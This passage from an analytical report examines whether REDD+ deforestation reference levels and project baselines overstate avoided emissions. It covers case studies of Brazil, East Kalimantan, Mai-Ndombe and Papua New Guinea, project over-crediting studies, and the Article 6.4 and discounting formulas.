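where *w*ⱼ is the weight of place *j*. To see whether chance could explain the gap, researchers usually repeat the calculation for places that had no programme and count how many show a gap as large. With only one enrolled province, a modest effect is easily lost in the noise. A whole country is harder still to match, because other countries have different laws, currencies and crops.

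A researcher can also forecast clearing from the jurisdiction's own past. The researcher fits a statistical model to how clearing varied with factors such as rainfall and crop prices before the programme, then uses it to predict clearing during the crediting period. The estimated effect is the difference between predicted and actual clearing. This method needs no comparison places, but the estimate will include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

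| What lowered clearing in the province | Comparison with other provinces | Forecast from the province's own past |
|---|---|---|
| The provincial programme | Included in the effect | Included |
| A national policy that works equally well everywhere | Left out | Included |
| A fall in beef prices | Left out, if the other provinces also raise cattle | Left out, if the model contains beef prices |
| Ranchers moving to the comparison provinces | Included twice, as a fall here and a rise there | Included once |

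The easiest way to test whether a reference level was inflated is to wait and compare it with what happened later. This works well when the level depends on something visible, such as the plantations that the Republic of the Congo expected but companies mostly did not plant. It is much less useful if the country has adopted new policies since.

### Brazil's Amazon level

Brazil matters more than any other case because its reported reductions for 2006 to 2015, 6.1 billion tonnes, make up 42% of the 14.69 billion that all countries have reported to the UN convention.

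Brazil's level for the Amazon is the average of yearly emissions since 1996. Every five years the government adds the latest years to the average and keeps the early ones. The Government of Brazil's *Anexo Técnico referente à Decisão 14/CP.19* gives a level of 1,106 million tonnes a year for 2006 to 2010 and 908 million for 2011 to 2015. Measured emissions averaged 512 million tonnes a year in the first period and 277 million in the second. Brazil therefore reported total reductions of 2,971 million tonnes for the first period and 3,155 million for the second.

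There is little sign that Brazil tried to set its reference level as high as possible. The level contains no forecast. The government started the averaging period in 1996 partly to leave out the 1995 peak in clearing, which would have raised the average. When newer satellite images showed that past emissions had been 0.23% higher, it kept the lower level. It submitted the level to the UN only in 2014, when it already knew the emissions for 2006 to 2010, but it had used the average for 1996 to 2005 in its 2008 national climate plan.

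The rule for updating the level has a large effect on the later results. The table applies four rules to Brazil's own emissions figures.

| Rule for the level | Reduction, 2006–2010 (million tonnes) | Reduction, 2011–2015 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 1996, extended every five years (Brazil's rule) | 2,971 | 3,155 |
| Average of 1996–2005, never updated | 2,971 | 4,145 |
| Average of the previous ten years | 2,971 | 2,976 |
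| Average of the previous five years | 3,604 | 1,174 |

A five-year average would at first have given Brazil a higher reference level, because it would have consisted mostly of the years of heaviest clearing, 2002 to 2005. For 2011 to 2015, it would have cut the reported reduction by almost two-thirds, to 1,174 million tonnes, which is how much emissions fell from the previous five years. Brazil reported another 1,981 million tonnes because its reference level was higher than its average emissions in those previous five years.

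The effect grows with time. Brazil's reference level for 2016 to 2020 is as high as 750 million tonnes a year because it still includes emissions from the late 1990s. If emissions had stayed at their 2011–2015 average, Brazil could have reported a reduction of 473 million tonnes every year, worth $2.4 billion a year at $5 a tonne. If the reference level had been the average of the previous ten years, Brazil could have reported 117 million tonnes a year.

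### Policy or a high starting period

Whether these reductions are real depends on what would have happened in the Amazon after 2005 without new policies, and the evidence can be read in two ways.

The interpretation that favours Brazil is that government policy reduced clearing. In mid-2004 the government launched an action plan that created protected areas, tightened law enforcement and set up a satellite system to alert inspectors to new clearing. *Role of Amazon Protected Areas* (2018) attributes 37% of the fall in deforestation between 2004 and 2006 to the expansion of protected areas. From 2008 the government also cut off public farm credit in the municipalities with the most clearing. Crop and beef prices recovered from 2008, yet clearing kept falling until 2012, which is hard to explain without the policies.

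On the other reading, Brazil started from a period of unusually high clearing that was going to end anyway. West, Börner and Fearnside (2019) point out in *Climatic Benefits From the 2006–2017 Avoided Deforestation in Amazonian Brazil* that soy and beef prices fell between 2004 and 2007 while Brazil's currency rose by more than 50% against the dollar, which made exports much less profitable. About 70% of the total decline in clearing came in those years, before many of the best-regarded measures took effect.

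Both readings are partly right. West, Börner and Fearnside cite earlier research that attributes 56% of the decline to government policy. If that share held for 2006 to 2010, policy prevented about 1,700 million of the 2,971 million tonnes, and prices and other causes account for the remaining 1,300 million.

But even the 1.7 billion tonnes are additional only if Brazil would not have adopted the policies without payment. Brazil launched the Amazon Fund in 2008, so the fund cannot have caused the reductions for 2006 and 2007, which come to 1,028 million tonnes, more than a third of the five-year total. At most, Brazil may have acted partly in the hope of payment, since governments had begun to negotiate over avoided deforestation in 2005. Payment is more likely to have made a difference in later years, when it might have helped to keep an unpopular policy going.

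Later events suggest that the old average had become too high. In 2012 Brazil weakened its forest law and pardoned much illegal clearing, and deforestation started to rise again. By 2018 it reached 7,900 square kilometres a year, 73% above its low point but only 40% of the 1996–2005 average. This isn't a clean test, because much of the enforcement was still in place. In January 2019 Brazil still asked the Green Climate Fund to pay for reductions measured against the 1996–2010 average, for 2014 and 2015, when clearing was already trending upwards.

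Brazil's national climate plan originally used a stricter baseline, which dropped every four years to the previous period's target. Against this baseline, West, Börner and Fearnside estimate that Brazil avoided 1.5 billion tonnes between 2006 and 2017, a quarter of what it reported to the UN for a shorter period. About half of the gap comes from the area of forest saved, which was roughly 62,000 square kilometres under the plan's baseline and 120,000 under the UN level. The other half comes from carbon. Brazil's figures imply about 510 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each hectare saved, while the researchers arrived at about 240. They used several different carbon maps, left out dead leaves and twigs, and subtracted the carbon in the crops and grass that replace the forest. (The two areas also differ slightly.)

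None of this came up when two experts reviewed Brazil's results for 2006 to 2010. Brazil had measured them the same way as its reference level, and the UNFCCC's 2015 report calls them "accurate to the extent possible".

Donors have paid for very little of the 6.1 billion tonnes. At $5 a tonne, the full amount would cost $31 billion, and the Amazon Fund had raised $1.2 billion by 2019. Even if only one tonne in twenty was additional, donors could argue that they got what they paid for, though they couldn't identify the additional tonnes. That argument would fail if Brazil sold the rest as carbon credits.

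### East Kalimantan

East Kalimantan allows a sharper test, because other parts of Indonesia had no such programme. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility agreed to pay the province for results across 12.7 million hectares from July 2019 to the end of 2024. Its *ER Monitoring Report (ER-MR)* (2023) counts 26.2 million tonnes of reductions for the first 18 months, not including a further 9.2 million set aside as insurance against later forest loss.

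*Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* uses synthetic control and finds no statistically significant effect in the province. Its second test, a time-series model that uses the province's own past and the observed drivers of clearing, does show significant reductions in the early years of the crediting period, but they did not last.

The two results can both be correct if national policy caused the fall in clearing. Suppose people in a province used to clear 50,000 hectares a year. A national crackdown then lowers clearing by 40% in every province, and the provincial programme adds nothing. Clearing in the province falls to 30,000 hectares. It also falls to 30,000 in the weighted mix of other provinces that synthetic control uses for comparison, so that method estimates an effect of zero. A model based only on the province's past clearing, rainfall and the price of palm oil predicts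 48,000 hectares, so it estimates a reduction of 18,000. A reference level averaged over the years before the crackdown gives a reduction of 20,000, and the donor pays for all of it.

The researchers favour this explanation. Clearing fell across Indonesia, plausibly because of reforms the national government made after 2015, and the provincial programme relied on many of the same reforms. The dates also fit. The reference period ran from July 2006 to June 2016, according to the auditor AENOR (2025), so nearly all of it came before the reforms, while the whole crediting period came after them. However, a reform made in 2016 should have lowered clearing before 2019 as well, so the explanation works best if the reforms took several years to have their full effect.

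Another possibility is that the programme had a real but modest effect at first, which synthetic control was not sensitive enough to detect in a single province. Farmers may also have been running out of forest to clear. The Indonesian government claims to have reduced deforestation by 90% in a decade, but researchers accuse it of measuring from an extreme year. They put the fall at 50% to 69%, and attribute it to earlier policies and to the smaller amount of forest left in many regions (Mongabay's *Indonesia's deforestation claims under scrutiny over cherry-picked data* (2025)). A shortage of forest would reduce clearing in both East Kalimantan and the comparison provinces, and no government would deserve payment for that reduction.

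If national reforms did cause the fall, it could still be additional for Indonesia as a whole, provided the prospect of forest money helped bring about the reforms. Synthetic control can't test this, because it compares provinces with each other and so misses any effect common to all of them. The study does undermine the case for paying East Kalimantan as though its own programme had produced 26 million tonnes of reductions. The evidence for that narrower conclusion is good, but it covers only one province, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the programme had no effect.

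### Mai-Ndombe and Papua New Guinea

Mai-Ndombe, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has 9.8 million hectares of forest, according to the campaign group EIA. In September 2018 the World Bank agreed to buy 11 million tonnes of emission reductions from the province for $55 million. REDD-Monitor's *The lost REDD decade highlighted by counterfactual baseline nonsense* (2019) cites the deal as an example of what is wrong with paying for reductions measured against an imagined future.

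The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (2024) reports that the province's reference level is 33.2 million tonnes a year and that its programme was expected to reduce emissions by 40.3 million tonnes between 2019 and 2024. That reduction is 20% of the reference level summed over those six years. If the level were 10% too high, the error alone would account for about half of the expected reduction.

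The results so far are much smaller. In a presentation, the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility counts 3.9 million tonnes, about six weeks of emissions at the reference rate. Such small results don't rule out an inflated level. Inflation should make reductions easy to report, but clearing may have increased for reasons not foreseen when the level was set, or the level may have been too high while actual emissions stayed close to it. The auditor SCS (2025) raised 35 major points for correction, all of which the programme resolved. SCS issued its opinion that the level met the fund's criteria in March 2025, three months after the crediting period had ended.

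In Papua New Guinea, the choice of method decides whether there was any reduction at all. The country measured its results for 2014 and 2015 against the straight line that it had drawn through its emissions for 2001 to 2013. PNG REDD+ gives the formula:

level = 1,679,607 × year − 3,339,358,085

Papua New Guinea's reference level was 43.4 million tonnes for 2014 and 45.1 million for 2015, or 88.4 million together. The country reported a reduction of 9.0 million, so it must have emitted about 79.4 million. The trend line used to set the level gives an average of 31.6 million tonnes a year for 2001 to 2013. If the level had been set at that average, the country would have exceeded it by 16 million tonnes over the two years and had no reduction to report.

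The arithmetic alone doesn't justify calling this inflation. Emissions rose well above the old average, though by less than the line predicted. Either the country slowed the rise or the rise was slowing by itself, and we can't tell which from two years of data.

### Projects with jurisdictional baselines

Single-site projects have overstated avoided deforestation far more than national and regional programs have. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality* reports that projects in one recent review had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as independent estimates justify. The certifier Verra has since introduced a method, VM0048, that calculates a project's baseline from data on the whole jurisdiction instead of a reference area chosen for the project.

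*Fewer Credits, More Credibility* (Pankhurst, 2025), a master's thesis at Bangor University, applied VM0048 retrospectively to Colombian projects that other researchers had already evaluated. The new baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the old ones (range 59% to 94%). They also predicted avoided deforestation close to the independent estimates, which matters more because anyone can make a baseline conservative by setting it very low.

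This is encouraging, but it is one thesis on one country. It supports taking the choice of comparison area away from the developer, but provides little evidence on whether national reference levels are accurate. Pankhurst also notes that a baseline fixed in advance can't account for changes in clearing that past trends don't reflect. A sudden national crackdown, like the one that may explain East Kalimantan, is such a change.

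### How much of the total is hot air

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives one of the few overall estimates. It has "medium-high confidence" that 60% to 100% of reported reductions would not have happened without REDD+. If this range holds for the 14.69 billion tonnes reported to the UN convention, up to 5.9 billion tonnes of those reductions would have happened without it.

The range looks too optimistic for that total. Brazil's reductions for 2006 and 2007 make up 7% of it, and they came before there was a fund to pay for them. If 44% of Brazil's reported reductions up to 2015 were due to prices and other outside causes, that would be 2.7 billion tonnes, or 18% of the world total, not counting reductions from policies Brazil would have adopted unpaid. Rethink Priorities also draws on evidence about payments to landholders rather than governments. In the one randomised trial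 it cites, payments reduced forest loss by 88% among the people who enrolled. That is a good reason to pay landholders, but it can't show whether a government's reference level is right.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2023) defends jurisdictional programmes by arguing that developing countries with forests face a choice between joining REDD+ and developing in the usual way, so properly run programmes with conservative reference levels are additional. This is a reasonable account of why countries might need paying, but it assumes that the reference level is conservative, which is the point in dispute. Brazil had also already turned away from its usual path before the money came.

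National climate targets can also introduce hot air into baselines. NewClimate Institute (2018) warns against carelessly deriving baselines from these targets, because some may allow more emissions than the country would have produced anyway.

The evidence is strongest that some reductions in clearing had causes other than the payment programs. The timing of changes in Brazil's exchange rate and export prices is consistent with their having lowered clearing, and clearing in East Kalimantan did not fall detectably more than in the comparison places. There is also good evidence that honest methods produce large errors. Teo and colleagues found that a typical forecast was wrong by 78%. These errors can be in either direction, as Colombia's historical average showed.

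The evidence that governments inflate their reference levels deliberately is much weaker. They have the motive and plenty of opportunity, and they have projected rising trends more readily than falling ones. But Garcia and Sanford found no systematic sign that jurisdictions timed their enrolment to profit, and Brazil left out a peak year that would have raised its payments if included. The published figures can't prove intent. That would take something like a ministry's drafts comparing the payments under several reference periods.

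## What do the project studies show about how baselines become inflated?

Single-site projects give the clearest evidence of how baselines become inflated, because researchers can track deforestation in comparable forest outside a project over the same years. In these projects, a company or charity protects one forest and sells carbon credits, usually certified by Verra. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), combines six evaluations of 44 projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020.

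Some evaluators used synthetic control, and others matched individual plots of land. In one version of matching, researchers pair each sampled 30-by-30-metre plot of project forest with a plot outside the project in the same country and ecological region. The two plots must be similar in elevation, slope, past clearing nearby, and travel time to a health centre, a proxy for distance to markets. The researchers then compare how much forest the two groups of plots lose after the project begins.

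By these measures, 36 of the 44 projects lost less forest than the comparison land, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Together, the developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluators found, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 26.5. For the average project, the ratio was 4.1.

A few very large projects are the main reason the total is so much worse than the average. Without the nine biggest issuers of credits, the ratio was about 4.0. The figure of 4.1 also makes the projects look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out the eight that lost more forest than their comparison land. But three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed.

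As with national levels, the error in the credits is proportionally larger than the error in the baseline. For example, if similar forest outside a project loses 400 hectares a year and the project loses 200, the real saving is 200 hectares. A developer who sets the baseline at 1,200 hectares, three times the correct figure, will claim a saving of 1,000 hectares, five times the real one.

### The wrong land and the wrong forecast

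A forest that is still standing has little past clearing on which to base a forecast. Developers therefore chose a reference area elsewhere, measured past clearing there, and used it to predict how much of the project's forest would be cleared.

Swinfield and colleagues traced the reference areas of 17 projects from maps in the project documents. These areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left. In 82% of cases, part of the reference area was more accessible than any part of the project. One reference area in Peru lay right beside its project, but its average travel time was 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Forest covered 78% of the reference area at the start of the reference period, and 95% of the project area when the project began. People clear accessible land first, so a baseline drawn from such an area will tend to overstate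 the threat to a remote forest.

The reference areas lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% on the matched land. With only 17 projects, this difference was not statistically significant.

Swinfield and colleagues then started from the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced one part of the calculation at a time until they reached the amount the developers had claimed.

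| Step | Avoided deforestation (% of forest a year) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 | |
| Use the developers' figures for clearing inside the projects | 0.20 | +2% |
| Use the developers' reference areas instead of matched land | 0.64 | +57% |
| Allow for the developers' maps, which show less clearing | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use the developers' forecasts | 0.95 | +78% |

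The fourth row is partly guesswork, because project documents did not report how much clearing the developers had measured in their reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues assumed that the developers' maps missed the same share of clearing there as inside the projects. Without that step, the forecasts would account for about 41% of the gap instead of 78%. If the step is instead subtracted from the reference areas' share, that share drops from 57% to 20%. The forecasts and the reference areas both matter either way, but the data don't show which matters more.

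The reference-area share of 57% may also include some error from timing. Swinfield and colleagues measured clearing in the reference areas during the earlier reference period, but in the matched land after the projects had begun. If clearing fell between those periods, some of the 57% comes from using old data, which a country can do as easily as a project.

### Letting the seller choose the method

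Verra allowed developers to choose among four main methods, each with its own options. In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) calculated seven alternative baselines for each of four projects to see how much this choice mattered. On average, the highest baseline was more than 14 times the lowest.

| Project | Lowest alternative (hectares) | Highest alternative (hectares) | Official baseline (hectares) |
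|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |

Much of the spread comes from having to predict where clearing will happen. Under two of the methods, the developer forecasts clearing for a whole region and then uses a risk map to distribute it across that region. Only the clearing assigned to the project area counts towards the baseline. Two reasonable algorithms can produce quite different maps from the same history, and the developer earns more from the map that assigns more clearing to the project area.

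The maps were often poor at predicting where clearing would happen. In one check of nine projects, the best simulation scored 11.7% on a scale where 100% is a perfect match with past clearing, and three scored below 1% (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*). Exact locations are hard to predict, and a low score would matter less if the developer sold credits for the whole region, but the location determines how many credits a single project gets.

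Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the official ones, as we would expect if developers chose methods to make more money. But the developers in Brazil and Peru could have chosen methods that gave baselines two or three times as high. The two projects whose official baselines exceeded every alternative are more suspicious. The Congolese project's reference area was about 650 kilometres away, and apparently more populated and closer to major markets. West, Bomfim and Haya instead used land around the project as the reference area, and different forest data may explain some of the other gaps between official and alternative baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya show that the rules left plenty of room for gaming, but not how often developers deliberately exploited it.

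A more credible baseline was possible under the same certification scheme. For the Suruí project in the Brazilian Amazon, researchers combined indigenous people's knowledge of the area with a properly tested model. Of 12 project baselines in the region, only this one followed a trend consistent with the later synthetic controls. (The project itself failed when illegal miners and ranchers moved in.)

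Auditors were poorly placed to insist on that standard. The developer hires them to check that the project follows the rules, even if the rules permit an implausible forecast. The certifier also typically collects a fee for each credit.

### The dispute over the evidence

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, by West, Wunder and colleagues, became widely known in January 2023, when newspapers used an early version to report that many forest credits were worthless. *Science* published the study that August. The study used synthetic controls for 26 project sites in six countries and found evidence of additional reductions at only six sites. For the 18 projects with enough data, the controls supported 5.5 million of an expected 89 million credits. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reported that the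 remaining credits, about 94%, did not represent real reductions.

In its *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023), Verra objected that the study covered only 24 of 93 registered projects and could not support conclusions about the rest. In December, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) published a longer rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard.

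They alleged that West, Wunder and colleagues had made two calculation errors. The first was comparing real savings with the 89 million credits that developers expected, although the projects had issued only 65 million. The second was including clearing from before the projects began when converting hectares into credits, which made each hectare saved appear to be worth fewer credits. By the rebuttal's own arithmetic, correcting both errors raises the share of real credits substantially, from 6.1% to 9.8%, but still leaves about nine in ten credits unsupported.

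The objection to the forest maps could matter much more. If a map misses some clearing and wrongly marks some standing forest as cleared, then

measured saving = true saving × (share of clearing detected − share of standing forest wrongly marked)

For wet tropical forest, Mitchard and colleagues put the two shares at 83% and 0.2%, so the study would have missed 17% of any saving. Correcting for that raises 9.8% to about 12%. In the drier parts of Africa the shares were 19% and 8%, so the study would have missed 89% of any saving, and a project that stopped all clearing would have appeared to stop about a tenth of it.

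In their rebuttal, Mitchard and colleagues also found some odd comparisons. West, Wunder and colleagues had compared one Congolese rainforest project with four areas, three of them mostly savanna. None of the four had logging concessions, whereas the project existed to keep a concession from becoming active. When Mitchard and colleagues applied stricter tests of how well the controls tracked the projects before they began, 24 of 30 failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven projects. These problems are good reason to distrust the estimate for any one project. Mitchard and colleagues suggested that matching pixels might work better.

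Later studies did match pixels or small plots, and they still found over-crediting. Swinfield and colleagues tested the objection that global maps show too little clearing. Inside 36 projects, a European Union map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps. Under a stricter definition of clearing, the two did not differ significantly. But West, Wunder and colleagues had used a different map, and the European Union map doesn't cover dry woodland. The objection therefore remains strongest in dry Africa, where the evidence is thin.

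*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) extended the synthetic-control evidence to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 19% of the projects met their reported targets, and 13.2% of tradable credits were supported by comparison with the controls. These results were better than in earlier studies, particularly in Brazil and Africa, but far below what the developers had claimed.

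### Could hidden threats explain the gap?

People in the carbon-credit industry also objected that outside researchers overlook local threats. A developer might set up a project because settlers are about to invade the forest, a threat the satellite data don't show. The matched land would then be safer than the project's forest would have been, so the comparison would understate how much forest the project saved. Statisticians call such a threat an unobserved confounder, because it affects both where the project is and how much forest would have been lost without the project.

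Statisticians met the same problem in the 1950s, when R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. His opponents calculated that the gene would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain their ninefold risk. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to forests in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. Developers of the 23 projects with comparable claims reported 123,099 hectares of avoided deforestation over five years, 3.9 times the independent estimate of 31,822 hectares. Two projects accounted for about half of the claimed area.

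The strongest measured influence was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest town. The researchers tested how many claims would become plausible if an unmeasured factor were equally strong, or two or three times as strong. Five of the 23 projects had claimed less than the estimate. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would explain the gap for another five and leave 13 over-credited. A factor twice as strong would leave eight, and one three times as strong would leave six, but nobody has proposed a factor that strong.

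So hidden threats may well account for some individual projects, but they are unlikely to explain the pattern. The test can't rule out errors in the maps or the statistical model, and 33 of the 36 projects in the main analysis were in the Americas.

| Source | Projects compared | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| West, Wunder and colleagues | 18 | 6%, or 10% after the rebuttal's corrections |
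| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |

The four studies overlap, because Swinfield and colleagues pooled results from the other three teams and several researchers worked on more than one study. The first two rows are in credits and the others are in hectares. Still, the teams used different maps and different ways of choosing comparison land, and each found that less than a third of the claims were justified.

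### What carries over to countries

A country that bases its reference level on its own past clearing doesn't choose an outside reference area, so it can't apply the rate from accessible farmland to a remote forest 650 kilometres away. It also doesn't need to predict which valley people will clear, because clearing anywhere in the country counts. The ratio of 10.7 therefore doesn't apply to national programmes. A national level can still be far above past emissions, but usually only if the government adds a forecast, as Guyana did.

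Countries that report to the UN convention choose their formula, years and definition of forest, much as project developers chose among Verra's methods. The UN's assessors are more independent than a project's auditors, but they also have to apply permissive rules. TREES and Verra's VM0048 remove much of this choice by prescribing the average and having independent data providers calculate it.

Both standards still have the problem that the forecast is fixed in advance. West, Wunder and colleagues note that project baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, whatever happened to crop prices or law enforcement. A jurisdiction's baseline lasts about half as long, which reduces the problem. Yet Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that clearing in jurisdictions without a programme can differ from such forecasts by as much as 100%. They would prefer to issue credits only against a counterfactual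 estimated afterwards (a later section considers whether that could work for countries). VM0048 also lets single projects operate inside a jurisdiction using a forecast of where clearing will occur, which was one of the steps that made the old project baselines unreliable.

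## Does crediting below the reference level solve the problem?

If reference levels tend to be too high, a buyer can protect itself by paying for less than the full gap between the level and the country's emissions. Buyers and standards use three main methods. In the formulas, *L* is the level and *E* is measured emissions.

- A flat discount removes the same share *d* from every result: credits = (1 − *d*) × (*L* − *E*)
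- A falling baseline drops each year by a share *k* of its starting value: credits in year *t* = *L* × (1 − *k* × *t*) − *E*
- An uncertainty deduction lowers the level by its margin of error *u*, so that poor data earn less: credits = *L* × (1 − *u*) − *E*

(Norway and Indonesia take their deduction for uncertainty off the reduction instead of the level, which makes it work like a flat discount.)

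In the example from the beginning, the reference level was 40 million tonnes, the country emitted 32 million, and it would have emitted 36 million without payment. Half of the 8 million tonnes it was credited for were additional. A flat discount of 50% would have given it the right number of credits, and so would lowering the level by 10%. But the buyer would have to know what the country would have emitted without payment to choose either figure, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need a discount.

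A flat discount corrects for less inflation than it seems to, because a small percentage error in the reference level causes a much larger percentage error in the credits. If a country reports a 20% reduction, the 35% that Norway and Indonesia deduct is enough only if the level is no more than 7% too high. Deforestation forecasts are usually off by much more than that.

### The Paris Agreement's formula

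The most explicit rules are for the carbon market that governments set up under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which the market's Supervisory Body adopted in 2025, combines a deduction for uncertainty with a falling baseline. It covers single projects, and a UNFCCC draft of July 2026 extends it to programmes of many projects. Neither version governs a whole country's reference level, but the formulas could be used for one.

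When a baseline rests on past emissions, the standard calculates two lower figures for the first year:

baseline less uncertainty = *B* × (1 − *u*)

baseline less minimum cut = *B* − 0.1 × (*B* − *A*)

Here *B* is the original baseline, *A* is the emissions expected with the project, and *u* is the gap between the central estimate and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, as a share of the estimate. The project uses whichever figure is lower. In later years, the cut must grow annually by at least 1% of the first year's baseline.

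The minimum cut is 10% of the expected reduction, not 10% of the baseline. News reports have been unclear about this. Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, for example, describes baselines "10% below business-as-usual emissions". In the country above, 10% of the baseline is 4 million tonnes, while 10% of the expected reduction is 0.8 million.

Suppose that country kept its emissions at 32 million tonnes for five years, and that its counterfactual stayed at 36 million. It would have saved 20 million tonnes, but an unadjusted level of 40 million would give it 40 million credits. With only the minimum cuts, its baseline would fall from 39.2 to 37.6 million tonnes and it would get 32 million credits. If *u* were 10%, the baseline would fall from 36 to 34.4 million and it would get 16 million credits, fewer than it had earned. The result depends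 mostly on *u*, which project developers calculate under an approved method. The new standards would barely lower the first-year baseline of a project that reported a small *u*, although the Supervisory Body's chair called them "quite radical and different", according to Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025).

Lowering the baseline by 1% a year corrects little where clearing is already falling. In the invented country whose clearing fell from 86,000 to 50,000 hectares, a ten-year average gave unearned credit for 15 million tonnes a year. The 1% reduction would remove an average of only 0.7 million tonnes a year over five years, because emissions there were falling about six times as fast as the baseline. Yet the same reduction can be severe for a country that has made a modest improvement and kept it up. If it holds its emissions 10% below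 the original baseline, it will earn no credits after ten years.

The campaign group Carbon Market Watch complained in *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025) that nobody had explained why the figure should be 1%. It pointed to an alternative from the consultancy Perspectives, in which the baseline falls in a straight line to zero by the country's net-zero target year. If that year were 25 years away, the baseline would fall by 4% of its starting level each year. This at least ties the rate to a promise the country has made, but the target date does not predict how much forest people would have cleared.

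Under TREES, ART's standard, the level drops only at renewal, after a country has already reduced its emissions. If clearing falls for reasons unrelated to the payments, the country gets unearned credits until the next renewal. ART has programmes in 27 jurisdictions that together hold a quarter of all tropical forest, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*. Most of the World Bank's programmes would also prefer to move to TREES as the bank's own funds close (Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Joint Funds Meeting Agenda Outline* (2026)).

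### What an uncertainty deduction can cover

Deductions for uncertainty work well against random measurement errors. Suppose a country estimates its past emissions from sample plots, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A baseline set at the central estimate will be too high half the time, but one set at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval will be too high only one time in forty.

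But a country can measure its past emissions perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened next. If the margin of error on the 40 million tonnes is 5%, the deduction lowers the level to 38 million, which is still 2 million above the counterfactual. If the country then buys better satellite images and reduces the margin to 1%, the level rises to 39.6 million and the over-crediting nearly doubles, from 2 to 3.6 million tonnes a year. The deduction rewards good data, as it is partly meant to, but it isn't based on the 4 million tonne difference between the original level and the counterfactual.

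The Article 6.4 standard is meant to go further. Its margin of error has to include all causes of uncertainty, which the UNFCCC draft specifies as including assumptions and models as well as measurements. The draft also suggests that where several counterfactual scenarios are plausible, the developer may have to use the most conservative one. Expert judgment can replace missing statistics.

In principle this covers a wrong counterfactual, but for forests the deduction needed may be too large to use. Teo and colleagues found that the usual statistical margins had a median of about 25%, while the typical forecast was wrong by 78%. A 25% deduction would lower our country's level to 30 million tonnes and leave it with no credits, although it had saved 4 million. A 78% deduction would lower the level to 9 million. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to report a narrow margin, and reviewers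 who want the scheme to survive have some reason to accept it. Schneider and colleagues warn that yearly swings in deforestation alone can make the reductions calculated for a single crediting period significantly too high or too low, and better forest maps will not remove those swings.

A different part of the Article 6.4 standard deals with the counterfactual more directly. Developers have to estimate business as usual, again conservatively, and recalculate it for every year of the crediting period. If it turns out lower than the adjusted baseline, they have to use it. The estimate must include policies already in force or due to start, with all legal requirements "deemed to be enforced". Applied to a country, such a rule would have removed much of the credit for national reforms that the payments didn't cause, which may be what happened in East Kalimantan. It could also remove nearly everything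 else, because a great deal of tropical clearing is illegal, and a baseline that assumed full enforcement would count almost none of it. (The standard allows for the fact that "regulatory environments vary", which may give a developer a way out.)

### Why a lower price makes the credits worse

By 2008, the Environmental Defense Fund, Greenpeace and Papua New Guinea had all proposed discounts to deal with spurious credits, which match no real reduction. In 2011, van Benthem and Kerr, the economists who argued for large schemes, showed that paying less makes the problem worse.

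In their model, the owner of each plot of forest knows *r*, the profit from clearing it, and without a scheme clears the plot if *r* is above zero. A buyer that wants the forest kept offers a payment *p* only for plots it expects the owner to clear. The buyer can see only an estimate of *r*, *r* + *ε*, where *ε* is a random error, so it will offer to pay for some plots that the owner would have kept anyway.

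| True profit from clearing | The buyer expects clearing and offers *p* | The buyer expects the forest to stay and offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or less | Owner takes the money and changes nothing | Forest stays |
| Between zero and *p* | Owner takes the money and keeps the forest | Owner clears |
| More than *p* | Owner refuses and clears | Owner clears |

If *S* is the number of plots in the top left cell and *R* is the number in the cell below it, then

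spurious share = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

The owners in *S* were never going to clear, so they have no costs and will accept any payment. Those in *R* give up a profit, and some will refuse if *p* drops. A lower price therefore reduces *R*, leaves *S* unchanged, and raises the spurious share. The share may stay the same if no owner's profit lies between the old price and the new one, but it cannot fall, whatever the pattern of profits or errors.

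Under a stricter baseline, the buyer offers payment only where the estimated profit from clearing is well above zero. An owner who would have kept the forest now needs a larger error in the estimate to qualify, so *S* shrinks. *R* shrinks too, because the buyer also turns away some owners who would have cleared. For most realistic patterns of profit and error, *S* shrinks faster, but van Benthem and Kerr could not prove that it always does.

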